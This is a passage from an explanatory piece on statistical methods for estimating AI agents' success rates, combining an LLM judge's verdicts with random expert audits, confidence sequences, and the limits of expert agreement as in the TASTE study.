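With 1 for success and 0 for failure, the difference is −1 for each false pass, +1 for each false failure and 0 when the judge and expert agree. The average is (3 − 15)/100, or −0.12, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. This is the difference estimator, the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable labels.

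Its standard error has one part from the judged runs and one from the audit:

standard error = √(variance of judge's verdicts / judged runs + variance of differences / audited runs)

The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. The variance of the differences is 0.18 − 0.12², or 0.1656. The standard error is therefore √(0.24/1,000 + 0.1656/100), or about 0.044, and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 57%. The judge's 60% lies outside it. (The formula treats the two samples as separate. Because the audited runs are also among the 1,000, the exact figure is slightly lower, about 0.042.)

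The experts' verdicts alone (48 successes in 100 runs) give a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52/100), or 0.050. Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts therefore makes the estimate about as precise as an expert audit of 130 runs would be without them. The gain is modest because this judge is wrong on 18% of runs. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit, so judging more runs would barely reduce it.

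A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If false passes and false failures are equally common, the variance of the differences equals the judge's error rate, while the variance of the experts' verdicts is at most 0.25. A judge with balanced errors on more than a quarter of runs therefore adds noise. The remedy is to replace each of the judge's verdicts with the chance of success it implies. In the table, 75% of the runs the judge passed and 7.5% of the runs it failed were successes. Using 0.75 and 0.075 in place of 1 and 0 gives the same estimate, 0.48, and lowers the standard error to about 0.039.

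### Why a correction from another agent can fail

Evaluators often measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every agent. Ameur and colleagues show that this can go wrong when a judge grades some kinds of run, such as long ones, less accurately than others. If one agent produces more of those runs, the judge's average error rates will be different for that agent, even if nothing in the judge's input identifies the agent.

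Suppose the agent in the example above is agent A, with a success rate of 48%. Agent B succeeds on only 40% of runs, but its failures are harder to spot, and the judge catches 55% of them, compared with 71% of A's. The judge passes 64.5% of B's runs. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on A gives B an estimated success rate of 55%, which wrongly ranks B above A.

The formula for the error is

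bias = [p × (sensitivity for B − borrowed sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (borrowed specificity − specificity for B)] / (borrowed sensitivity + borrowed specificity − 1)

where p is B's true success rate. Here it gives 0.60 × (0.712 − 0.55)/0.649, or about 0.15. More calibration data from agent A wouldn't reduce this bias, because A's error rates are already correct for A.

Real error rates can vary much more than this. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest runs or those that hit a limit. Corrections calibrated on the other agents produced estimates of an agent's success rate that ranged from 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and they note that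 it doesn't prove length caused the drop.

Calling the same judge several times and taking a majority vote may widen the gap in accuracy between short and long runs. If the judge is right 90% of the time on short runs and 40% on long ones, a majority of five independent calls is right about 99% of the time on short runs and 32% on long ones.

An evaluator could instead calibrate the judge separately for each kind of run. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and amount of tool use. They counted a group as covered if the calibration data had at least five successes and five failures in it:

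| Method | New runs in covered groups | Average error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 calibration labels | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 calibration labels | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 calibration labels | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 calibration labels | 81% | 7.7 points |
| Random audit of 12% of the new runs | Not needed | 1.8 to 2.0 points |

The paper doesn't report how many new runs the audit covered, so we can't tell from the table which method needed fewer labels in total. But labels from the agent under evaluation avoided a problem that even thousands of labels from elsewhere only partly solved. In another simulation, with four agents, the borrowed correction never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts, even with perfectly measured error rates. Random audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

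These results come from simulations, some based partly on real data. Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

### Giving some runs a higher chance of an audit

An evaluator can randomly select runs to audit, favor unusual ones, and still estimate the overall rate, as long as every run has a known chance of selection above zero. The evaluator then weights each audited run by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

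In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 runs were unusual. If the evaluator audits each unusual run with a chance of 1/2 and each ordinary run with a chance of 1/18, the audit will contain about 50 of each. The 20 errors among the audited unusual runs count for 2 each and the 4 among the audited ordinary runs count for 18 each, which gives 40 + 72 = 112 errors, the correct total. The same expert work now reveals the causes of unusual results and gives an unbiased error rate, though the rate is less precise because it depends heavily on the 4 errors from ordinary runs.

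Ameur and colleagues combine this weighting with a prediction for every run. Each run contributes

predicted success + (expert verdict − predicted success) / chance of an audit

if experts graded it, and just the predicted success if they didn't. The average contribution is the estimated success rate.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Suppose the prediction is 0.75 and the chance of an audit is 1 in 10. A run that failed contributes 0.75 when nobody audits it and 0.75 − 0.75/0.1 = −6.75 when someone does. Its average contribution is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 6.75 = 0. For a run that succeeded, the average is 1. Better predictions make the contributions less extreme, which narrows the interval. The prediction for a run must not use that run's expert label, or the errors may no longer cancel.

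An evaluator gets the most precise success rate by auditing runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of success. This favors runs whose result is hard to predict. In the worked example, it would mean about 71 audits of judge passes and 29 of judge failures, but would lower the standard error only from 0.039 to 0.038. Ameur and colleagues also found a small benefit in their simulations, where giving every run an equal chance of being audited produced a variance about 8% above the ideal. A simple random sample is therefore good enough for most evaluators, unless they also want more of a particular kind of run.

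The method's guarantee holds only if reviewers audit exactly the runs that were randomly drawn. If they skip long trajectories or swap a difficult run for an easier one, the recorded selection probabilities are wrong.

### Auditing as runs arrive

A company may want to keep auditing after release and stop once the answer is clear. But an ordinary 95% interval is misleading if the company checks it after every run, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate by luck. When Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 runs and checked the interval after each run, it excluded the true rate at least once in 46.5% of the streams.

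A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for repeated checking. The version they use tests every possible success rate with an imaginary bet:

1. For each possible rate, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1, half of it on the true rate being higher and half on its being lower.
2. After each run, the evaluator takes the run's contribution from the formula above and subtracts the rate being tested. The first half of the stake grows if the result is positive and shrinks if it is negative, and the other half does the reverse.
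3. If the two halves together ever reach 20, the evaluator rules that rate out.
4. The rates not ruled out form the current interval.

If a rate is correct, betting against it makes no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. In the simulation, the intervals contained the true rate at every point in 99.5% of the streams. They were wider on average than ordinary intervals, so the evaluator needs more data for the same precision.

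The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. An update to the agent can change the success rate, so the evaluator has to start a new sequence. To monitor several agents at once, the evaluator must use a stricter limit for each. With five agents, each agent's stake would have to reach 100 instead of 20.

### How far to trust the experts

All these formulas treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts can disagree. Drozdov and colleagues kept only legal questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and the human baseline for agreement on whether a whole answer was correct was still only 87.9%. Singh and colleagues' annotators sometimes differed far more. For one set of retail calls, three annotators scored whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors, and their averages were 0.20, 0.26 and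 0.65, so the result of an audit by a single annotator could depend heavily on which one did it.

Expert mistakes distort the measured success rate most when successes are rare. Suppose experts wrongly pass 5% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of successes. A true success rate of 48% would be measured as 48.2%, but a true rate of 5% would be measured as 9.5%. A second expert should therefore check every reported success on a benchmark like SpatialBench-Long, plus a random sample of the failures.

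Experts should not know which agent produced a run or what score it got, because either could influence their verdict. Salunkhe and colleagues hid the automated scores from their graders, and First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, removed the systems' names from their solutions before experts graded them. Blinding doesn't help if the graders lack the right evidence or are answering the wrong question. The blind graders in GAUGE were lay people who rated how satisfying the conversations were, so their failure to detect unsuccessful runs doesn't show that experts would also fail.

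A majority vote produces a verdict when experts disagree, but it doesn't record why they disagreed. Singh and colleagues instead sent conversations with strong disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator. The experts can also discuss the case to find out whether someone misread the run or the criterion is ambiguous. If the criterion is ambiguous, the evaluator should rewrite it and have the experts grade again, since more votes won't make it clearer.

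Expert work takes time. Writing and reviewing each question in Legal Research Bench took about four attorney-hours. First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, which is about sixty expert-days for at most fifty solutions. If a customer call takes half an hour to grade, having three experts grade 100 calls would take 150 hours. Having one expert grade every call and a second grade a random fifth of them would take 60 hours. This would still measure how often experts disagree, but it would leave most single-expert mistakes uncorrected.

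### A task where models fell short of experts

Research proposals have no outcome grader, since nobody can run every proposed project to see which was best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

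Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the preferences they felt strongly confident about. Pressure to agree with a discussion partner can't easily explain the increase, because each researcher was compared only with the two in the other discussion. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

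Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of pairs. Its lead over guessing is about as large as the margin of error, which is about 10 points either way with 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are strong at agentic work.

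Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals answer the same question because they give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

The comparison gave the researchers an advantage, because they could discuss and revise their scores while the models answered without discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

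TASTE measures preferences between two proposals, so its 60% doesn't estimate how often a judge misgrades a finished run against a rubric. The paper is more useful as a guide to running an audit. If each researcher had judged once, without discussion, the labels would have predicted other researchers' preferences little better than a coin flip. After the discussion, dropping the unclear pairs made the labels more dependable, but an audit meant to estimate a success rate can't drop unclear runs. If experts can't agree on a run in the random sample, the evaluator has to keep it and report how much the estimate changes when the run counts as a success or as a failure.
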